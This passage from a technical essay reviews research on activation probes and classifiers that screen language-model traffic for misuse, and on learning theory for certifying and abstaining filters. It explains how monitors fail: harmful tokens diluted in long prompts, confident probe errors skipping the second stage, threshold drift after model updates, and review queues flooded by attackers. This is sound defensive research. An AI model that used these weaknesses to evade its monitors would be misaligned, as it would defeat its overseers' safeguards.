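The probe flags the first prompt and misses the second, although it gives the harmful tokens the same scores in both. With these scores, the average score drops to zero at 250 tokens.

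An attention probe takes a weighted average of token scores and learns which tokens to weight more heavily. With this weighting, it takes a longer prompt to dilute the scores of harmful tokens, but the weighting may not prevent dilution entirely. Suppose a 10,000-token prompt contains 50 harmful tokens that score 4 each, and the other 9,950 tokens score −1 each. If each harmful token has 20 times the weight of any other token, the prompt's score is still negative, at (50 × 20 × 4 − 9,950)/(50 × 20 + 9,950), or about −0.54.

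Taking the highest token score instead of the average gives +4 for both prompts, so harmless text can no longer dilute the attack's score. But a single high-scoring harmless token then causes a false alarm, and a longer prompt is more likely to contain one. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, the probability of a false alarm is about 0.01% for a 100-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt.

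Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that computes a weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest of these averages. With equal weights, a run of ten harmful tokens scoring +4 each still averages +4, but a run with one stray token at +4 and nine at −1 averages only −0.5.

### Error rates on each test set

The table gives error rates in per cent. The last column is for Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions to detect misuse.

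| Test set | Linear probe, average | Attention probe | Selected probe | A probe that takes maximums | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.05 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.12 | 0.3 |
| Short security questions flagged | 11.41 | 10.07 | 6.71 | 6.04 | 14.09 |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged | 8.20 | 3.28 | 11.48 | 9.84 | 19.67 |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.23 | 82.14 | 0.7 |
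| Short attacks missed | 13.69 | 9.98 | 8.58 | 9.51 | 8.58 |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.32 | 35.91 | 26.25 | 20.85 | 13.51 |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13 | 87.88 | 3.03 | 0.0 | 6.06 |

The linear probe caught most short attacks but almost none of the long ones. The probe that takes maximums caught every long attack but also flagged most of the ordinary long prompts. The selected probe largely avoided both failures, although its training data contained no long prompts.

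Training on long prompts also reduced the share of long attacks that the attention probe missed, from 87.88% to 1.34%, with false alarms on 1.17% of ordinary long prompts, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Either a better architecture or more suitable data could therefore solve the problem for long inputs, but neither was enough for all the test sets. The selected probe still missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks, about three times its miss rate for short attacks, and its training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that generalising broadly takes both a suitable architecture and training on varied distributions.

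When the researchers compared their designs on public datasets with no shift between training and test data, the ordinary attention probe was among the best and scored slightly higher than the selected design. A test on familiar data would therefore not necessarily have identified the right architecture. The researchers also developed the new designs to handle long prompts, so success on those prompts is weaker evidence of how the designs would perform under unanticipated shifts. All the probes and language models they tested remained vulnerable to deliberate attempts to avoid detection.

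### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

A two-stage filter uses a cheap classifier for most inputs and an expensive one for the rest. In the Gemini version, the probe passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. In the version with the lowest error, the language model handled about 8% of prompts according to the main results, or about 3% according to an appendix. The uncertainty is large, and most of the confidence intervals overlap.

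The combination can do better than Flash alone because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. But the second stage cannot correct the first stage's confident mistakes, because it never receives those cases. In the example, the averaging probe scores the long attack at −0.975, so with a lower threshold of −0.5 the attack gets through without reaching the language model. Some guard models confidently score unfamiliar harms as safe, and sending only uncertain cases onward doesn't help with those.

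*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system in which the first stage only selects exchanges for the second to examine, so it can be much more sensitive than a filter that refuses requests itself. Suppose the first stage flags 10% of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly refuses 1% of those. The system then refuses only 0.1% of harmless exchanges. An attack must be flagged at both stages to be blocked, so if each stage catches 95% of the attacks that reach it, the system catches about 90%. In the paper, this design and other improvements cut the extra computation by a factor of 5.4 while leaving the system about as robust as the earlier single-stage version.

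### Reflection AI's probe

Reflection AI built a probe that monitors its Beam model throughout long tasks. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that the probe detected 93.1% of harmful segments. A segment is one request, action or explanation within a conversation. The probe has about 350,000 weights. It updates a running summary of the conversation at every token, so its score can depend on earlier messages.

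The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. On the test set, it flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations and 10.83% of harmless segments. Most of those segments were in conversations that also contained harm, and on inspection many appeared to be harmful after all. With a limit of 1% instead of 5%, the probe detected only 65.0% of harmful segments.

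The test data were close to the training data. Both came from real use, an automated campaign of simulated attacks and two outside vendors. The same procedure, based on a language model, labelled both. The researchers kept related conversations together in either the training set or the test set. But the 93.1% mainly measures in-distribution performance, like the usual tests that Fomin compared with leaving out a whole dataset.

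In a separate test, Alfano and colleagues measured how well probes transfer when the data source changes. They trained one probe only on the simulated campaign and another on a mixture of all the sources, with similar numbers of segments. They scored each probe by its average recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 10%, rescaled so that chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1. The table also lists the average recall corresponding to each score.

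| Training data | Score on campaign conversations | Score on real-use and vendor conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign only | 0.937 (88% recall) | 0.698 (43% recall) |
| All sources | 0.930 (87% recall) | 0.836 (69% recall) |

The probe trained only on the campaign lost about half its recall on the other sources. Smaller changes within the campaign mattered much less. For instance, training on simulated tools instead of real ones lowered the score on real tools by only 0.012. More varied training data improved performance considerably on the other sources and barely reduced it on the campaign, which supports the conclusion from Gemini.

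The probe's advantage over a general language model also shrank on unfamiliar data. On the main test set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful segments, while the language model Kimi K3, given a written policy, caught 72.7%. But the probe had learned from about a million labels made by the same procedure that labelled the test set. On CyberSecEval, an outside collection of isolated requests, the probe caught 78.7% of harmful requests and Kimi K3 caught 75.5%. The probe also flagged 5.73% of harmless requests, compared with 2.93% for Kimi K3.

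The false positive rate did not carry over either. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 0.56% of harmless sessions in a separate collection of coding work, but about 19% of harmless conversations from one vendor. The 19% figure is imprecise because there were few such conversations.

### When the monitored model changes

A probe can also fail when the language model's inputs stay the same, because the probe classifies the model's activations, and an update to the model can change them. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such changes in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the activations of small Qwen models, then altered the activations of the test comments without retraining the classifier.

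The classifier's AUC fell from 0.85–0.90 to about 0.50, which is chance. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with more than 80% confidence. An operator who monitored only its confidence could easily have missed the failure.

Under the formula Sahoo and colleagues give, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 turns the activation vector by about 31 degrees, not the roughly 1 degree they report. The formula adds noise to each of 896 coordinates, so the noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, compared with 1 for the original vector. They acknowledge that real updates may change activations differently.

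In tests, real updates had milder but still serious effects. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) kept four kinds of probe fixed while changing the two language models they monitored. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method.

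The new models usually still contained the information the probes needed, but in a different form. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by the fairly lenient standard of recovering half the lost AUC or raising the AUC above 0.70.

A probe can fail as a filter without any change in its AUC, because AUC depends only on how the probe ranks inputs, not on the threshold. Suppose that harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful prompts have the same spread around a mean of 3. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts and 75% of the harmful ones. An update that shifts every score equally leaves the AUC unchanged, but raising the scores by 1 increases the false positive rate to about 9%, and lowering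 them by 1 reduces recall to about 37%.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) made 18 comparisons between earlier and later versions of public models, keeping the probe and its threshold fixed. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one, but the AUC never changed by more than 0.006. In the worst case, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The update from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model instead cut recall from 73.8% to 36.5%.

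Operators can correct the false positive rate without new labels if they kept the harmless prompts they used to set the threshold. Shire and Kim ran such prompts through the updated models and chose new thresholds from the scores. This brought the false positive rate back to about 1% in all nine comparisons in the first part of their study. Those comparisons included eight of the ten large increases.

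## What tests can certify about a filter, and classifiers that abstain

Before deploying a filter, an operator can run it on harmful conversations kept out of training and count the misses. Even if the filter misses none, its true miss rate may be above zero. How high the rate could plausibly be depends on the number of conversations tested.

### The rule of three

Suppose a filter misses a share p of the harmful conversations from some source. If the operator draws n test conversations independently from that source, the probability of no misses is (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

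(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

If a filter gets through n tests without a miss, we can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it holds because a filter with a higher miss rate would get through n tests without a miss less than 5% of the time. With 300 tests the limit is 1%, and with 30,000 it is 0.01%. A single miss raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

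The rule applies to any filter, whatever its architecture or capacity, but the tests have to be independent. If a team writes 100 attacks and a program paraphrases each one 300 times, the 30,000 results may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, for which the limit is 3%. The limit also applies only to inputs from the same source as the tests.

### The weight ratio

Let D be the distribution of the harmful test conversations and D′ the distribution of harmful conversations in use. The general theorem of Aaronson and colleagues compares two such distributions by their weight ratio, a quantity from earlier work on domain adaptation (learning from one distribution for use on another). For a tolerance ε, the weight ratio ρ(ε) is the smallest value of

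(probability of E under D) / (probability of E under D′)

over all events E that have a probability of at least ε under D′. An event can be any set of conversations, such as all those about gambling or all those that the filter misses. If the miss rate in use is at least ε, then the miss rate in testing is at least ρ(ε) times as large. After n clean tests, this gives, with 95% confidence,

miss rate in use ≤ the larger of ε and 3/(n · ρ(ε)).

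The table shows the limit after 30,000 clean tests, provided that ε is no larger than the limit itself.

| Weight ratio | Limit on the miss rate in use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 10% |
| 0 | none |

Suppose gambling accounts for 0.1% of the test conversations and 10% of the harmful conversations in use, with no other change. The ratio is then 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. Only about 30 of the 30,000 tests concern gambling, so the rule of three limits the miss rate on that topic to 3/30, or 10%. Missed gambling conversations could therefore make up 10% of 10%, or 1%, of all harmful conversations in use, which matches the table.

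If gambling never occurs in the test distribution, the ratio is zero, and the filter could miss every gambling request without failing a test. Any new kind of input that makes up at least a share ε of D′ also makes the ratio zero. If an operator somehow knew that new kinds made up at most 0.5% of harmful conversations, the filter might still miss all of them, but this would add at most 0.5 percentage points to the overall miss rate. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that a ratio of zero is possible in most of the cases people care about, which motivated their sparsity theorem.

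Nobody can measure the ratio for inputs not yet seen, and before deployment there is no sample of D′ at all. A later sample of live traffic shows which topics or languages have become more common, but the definition covers every event, including ones that depend on details nobody has thought to check. Long conversations rarely repeat word for word, so the exact texts a service received yesterday probably never appeared in its test set, and a direct estimate of the ratio would be zero even if nothing had changed. An analyst therefore has to choose a list of events to compare, and a new kind of harm may not show up in any of them. Attackers can also change D′ in response to the filter.

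Testing on a random sample of live traffic would bring the ratio to 1 for the period sampled. But if 100 conversations in a million are harmful, finding 300 harmful ones requires labelling about three million conversations, and even if the filter catches all 300, that only bounds its miss rate at 1%.

### Guarantees that could support a robust concept

In 2016, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considered which learning guarantees could support a concept that has to hold in new situations. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set the strict standard that the system should make no significant mistakes after a certain period. Uniform convergence, the basis of the classic sample bound, does not meet this standard because it limits errors only on further inputs from the training distribution.

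Online learning drops that assumption. The learner labels inputs one at a time and receives the correct label after each. Suppose one of 1,024 candidate rules is correct, and the learner always follows the majority of the rules that have made no mistakes so far. Each mistake by the learner eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes on any sequence of inputs. The bound doesn't limit when those mistakes happen, so one could come at the most important decision.

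In active learning, the learner chooses which inputs a person should label. If every question splits the remaining rules in half, ten answers identify the correct one among 1,024. But if each of the 1,023 wrong rules differs from the correct one at only one input, and that input is different for each rule, a question eliminates at most one rule, and the learner may need 1,023 questions. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* warns that active learners may ask about strange inputs instead of informative ones. Taylor and colleagues add that the usual guarantees assume either a very simple class of rules or test inputs from a distribution available during training.

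Another option is to let the learner answer "I don't know". Li, Littman and Walsh introduced such a framework in 2008, called KWIK ("Knows What It Knows"). In its simplest form, the learner works as follows:

1. Keep every candidate rule that agrees with all the labels so far.
2. If these rules all give the new input the same label, output that label.
3. Otherwise abstain, ask a person for the correct label and discard the rules that got it wrong.

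If the correct rule is among the candidates, the learner never discards it, so every label it outputs is correct. Each abstention eliminates at least one wrong rule, so with 1,024 candidates the learner abstains at most 1,023 times. In the red-pixel example, the learner would abstain on the first image with a yellow pixel, because "cat or dog" and its XOR with the pixel colour disagree there. A person's label for that image would then eliminate one of the two rules.

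Taylor's talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (MIRI, 2017) describes two main problems with this approach. The correct rule has to be among the candidates, and the method works only for very simple classes, such as a small finite set or linear rules with few inputs. According to Taylor and colleagues, a version that relaxes the first requirement may need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, even for linear rules.

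Networks that can memorise random labels show why a large class is a problem. For almost any new input, two settings of the weights can fit all the earlier labels but disagree on the new one. A learner that kept all these networks as candidates would abstain on nearly everything new. The simple method fails even for a cut-off on a line if the cut-off can be any real number. An opponent can always choose the next input between the highest known negative and the lowest known positive, so the learner never stops abstaining.

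### Rejecting individual inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, avoided this difficulty by giving the learner a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs at once. They assume that the correct rule belongs to a known class of VC dimension d and stays the same between training and use. The learner has n labelled training examples from one distribution and n test inputs, which an opponent may choose after inspecting the trained classifier. Their algorithm, Rejectron, has four steps:

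1. Train a classifier h that fits all the training labels.
2. Search the class for another rule that also fits all the training labels but disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only inputs not yet rejected.
3. If there is such a rule, reject every input on which it disagrees with h, and search again.
4. If there is none, stop and use h on the remaining inputs.

The correct rule fits all the training labels. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs and had not rejected them, the correct rule would meet the condition in step 2, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The final error is therefore at most ε. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

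The search in step 2 uses an ordinary training program that finds the rule with the fewest errors. The program receives n + 1 copies of each labelled training example and one copy of each remaining test input, labelled with the opposite of h's label. A mistake on one training example adds more errors than mistakes on all the test inputs together, so the best rule fits the training data and disagrees with h on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.

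The algorithm never rejects a training example, because all the rules it uses agree there. New inputs from the training distribution are therefore unlikely to be rejected often. With probability at least 1 − δ, both the error on the test inputs and the share of new training-distribution inputs rejected are at most

√( (2d/n) · log₂(2n) ) + log₂(1/δ)/n.

For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, this limit is about 6%. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it shrinks as √(d/n), which is slower than the classic bound's d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some classes require this slower rate when the test distribution can differ from the training distribution.

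The algorithm may reject any number of test inputs, since all of them could be unfamiliar. The rejection rate in use is at most the rate on the training distribution plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event in training and in use. If 30% of the inputs in use are of entirely new kinds and the rest are like the training data, a 6% rejection rate on familiar inputs allows up to 36% in use. Inputs that are at most 100 times as common in use as in training add at most 100 times the training rejection rate. This is the weight-ratio argument applied to abstentions instead of misses.

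The unlabelled batch is essential because an opponent who finds a single error can submit the same input thousands of times, and a classifier that uses only the training data to decide when to abstain cannot detect the repetition. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) describes this work as the first to give abstention guarantees for every class of bounded VC dimension.

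Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea by training classifiers on 56,000 images of eight handwritten lower-case letters. Both test sets contained new images of these letters. One added capitals, and the other added thousands of near-copies of eight images that a classifier had mislabelled. With a suitable threshold, a simplified method that rejects inputs recognisable as test data had a low error rate and rejected few familiar letters on both sets. SelectiveNet, an existing network that learns from training data alone when to abstain, misclassified 0.81% of the images it accepted from the set with capitals, but 76.78% of those it accepted from the set with near-copies. It also rejected 21.08% of ordinary lower-case letters.

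The simplified method worked with a neural network, but the guarantee does not extend to deep networks in any useful way. The construction of Zhang and colleagues shows that a network with 202,352 weights can fit any labels on 100,000 small colour images. If half the images are used for training and half for testing, some such network fits every training label and contradicts h on every test image. Rejectron would then reject the entire test set, including images just like the training ones. The formula requires about 17 billion labelled examples to guarantee 5% for the network with 512 hidden units, whose VC dimension is at least 602,112. The algorithm also requires a program that always finds the best-fitting rule, and finding that rule is computationally intractable even for some very simple classes.

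### Rejecting a whole test set

Instead of judging each input, an algorithm can accept or reject the test set as a whole. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define two requirements for such an algorithm, which receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs:

- **Soundness:** if the algorithm accepts, its classifier has an error of at most ε on the test distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ.
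- **Completeness:** if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the algorithm accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Nothing is assumed about the test inputs. The basic version assumes that one rule in a known class is correct in both training and use, and the efficient algorithms need the training inputs to follow a simple distribution, such as a normal distribution. The algorithm could reject every test set that differs from the training data in some harmless way and still meet both requirements, because neither limits how often it may reject after a shift.

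One algorithm compares moments, which are averages of products of the inputs. It rejects if any moment up to degree k differs noticeably between the training and test distributions. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and predicts labels from the polynomial's sign. Suppose a bird and its background are each coded as 1 or −1 and match in 95% of the training images. The average of their product is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If birds and backgrounds are paired at random in use, the average falls to 0, and comparing second-degree moments detects the change.

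The method works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial. If the moments match, two polynomials that are close on average on the training distribution are also close on average on the test distribution. The correct rule is usually not a polynomial, so the proof places it between two polynomials, one never above it and the other never below it. If these two are close in training, they are also close at test time, and the correct rule still lies between them.

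Another method, for linear rules, is based on margins. Suppose training has fixed the direction of a line through the origin to within 1 degree. All the lines still possible give the same label to any input more than 1 degree from the learned line. The uncertain inputs lie in two wedges that together cover 4 of the 360 degrees, or about 1.1% of inputs spread evenly in all directions. The method accepts only if few test inputs fall in the wedges.

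The running time of these algorithms depends heavily on the class. In the table, d is the number of inputs, and O and Ω leave out constant factors.

| Class of rules | Training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, boundary through the origin | normal and similar distributions | polynomial in d/ε |
| Linear, any boundary | normal | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Decision trees of size s | random binary digits | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
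| Convex regions | normal | at least 2^Ω(d) |

Without a shift, a learner can learn convex regions in time that grows roughly as 2^√d, where d is the number of inputs. Ignoring constants, that is about a thousand steps for 100 inputs, compared with about 10³⁰ when the learner must also certify its result after a shift.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that rejecting whole test sets is computationally equivalent to rejecting single inputs, without assumptions about the training distribution. An algorithm that rejects a test set has found some difference between test and training inputs. Their method uses such differences to divide the inputs into regions. It rejects regions that contain almost only test inputs, and uses the algorithm's classifiers in regions where the algorithm accepts. Regions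 with almost only training inputs can have any label, because they hardly affect the test error. The equivalence implies that the task is hard even for linear rules with a margin. It becomes tractable for linear rules if the learner can ask for the labels of inputs of its choice before it receives the test set.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks. They cover networks that predict a number, not a label. For one hidden layer of sigmoid units and suitably bounded training inputs, the running time is polynomial. For a more general class that includes ReLU networks, it grows roughly as 2^(k√k · 2^(t−1)/ε), where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer and t is the number of layers of weights. With k = 512, t = 2 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 230,000,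 ignoring constants. This is an upper bound, so a faster algorithm may exist, but the bound is too large to guarantee a feasible running time for networks of practical size.

When no rule is perfect on both distributions, the error guarantee for these networks includes λ, like the older bound on error after a shift. The guarantee therefore weakens if a policy change gives the same request a different label, and unlabelled inputs are not enough to detect that change.

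### Abstaining on a stream of inputs

A filter usually has to decide on each conversation as it arrives. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) studies a stream in which some inputs come from a fixed but unknown distribution and an opponent inserts others. The learner is never told which are which. Mistakes on any input count against it, but abstentions count against it only on inputs from the fixed distribution.

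The algorithm uses brackets, pairs of rules that enclose a candidate rule from below and above. It outputs a label where the two rules of a bracket agree and abstains where they differ. If the correct rule is in the class, the number of mistakes after T inputs grows roughly as T^α and the number of abstentions as T^(1−α), for any chosen α between 0 and 1. With α = 1/2 and a million inputs, each is about 1,000 before class-dependent factors. Montasser cites an earlier proof that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable, even for certain classes of VC dimension 1.

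The theorem covers feed-forward networks of threshold units, but the factors that depend on the class are large. For linear rules with d inputs, the abstention bound includes a term that grows at least as fast as d². For a probe that reads 5,000 activations, that term is about 25 million before constants and logarithms, so the bound would still hold if the probe abstained on every one of a million inputs. The algorithm also keeps a separate weight for every bracket, and the number of brackets can grow exponentially with d. In the main version, the learner receives the correct label after every input. In a variant, it receives the label only when it does not abstain, but a filter with human reviewers gets most of its labels when it abstains.

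### Who handles the referred cases

When a filter abstains, someone else must decide. Suppose a service receives a million conversations a day, of which 20,020 are unfamiliar, and 20 of those are harmful. A filter that abstains on everything unfamiliar refers all 20,020 for review, though only about one in 1,000 is harmful. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes about 667 hours, which would require about 83 people working eight hours each. If the service can review only 1,000 cases, chosen at random, its reviewers will see one of the 20 harmful conversations on average.

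The service could instead block every unfamiliar conversation, but that would cause 20,000 false alarms a day, while letting them all through would miss the harmful ones. A larger model could review them at lower cost than people, but it would help only if it recognised harms that the filter does not, and its training data may have similar gaps. The burden can also fall mainly on one group of users, as when the detector flagged nearly all harmless Swahili conversations.

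Goldwasser and colleagues raise the same concern. Abstaining can prevent wrong labels for groups missing from the training data, but it can also deny those groups correct labels. Designers may also treat it as a substitute for collecting representative data. Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more varied data for classifiers that perform badly on dark-skinned faces, even at greater expense, or in some cases not using machine learning.

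The delay before review also matters. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running an image detector daily, sending its rejections for inspection and blocking offensive images afterwards. This limits the harm from an image that stays online, but a service cannot take back dangerous instructions that a user has already read. It has to hold such answers until a reviewer decides, which also delays users whose harmless requests are held for review.

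Adding reviewers' labels to the training data can reduce later referrals, as the 20 harmless Swahili examples did. The KWIK guarantee depends on this kind of learning, but its limit on abstentions assumes a fixed set of candidate rules. New topics, languages and software tools can keep producing harmless cases that the filter has not learned. Montasser's model does not penalise abstentions on an opponent's inputs, but an attacker could fill the review queue with thousands of strange, harmless messages before sending a harmful one.
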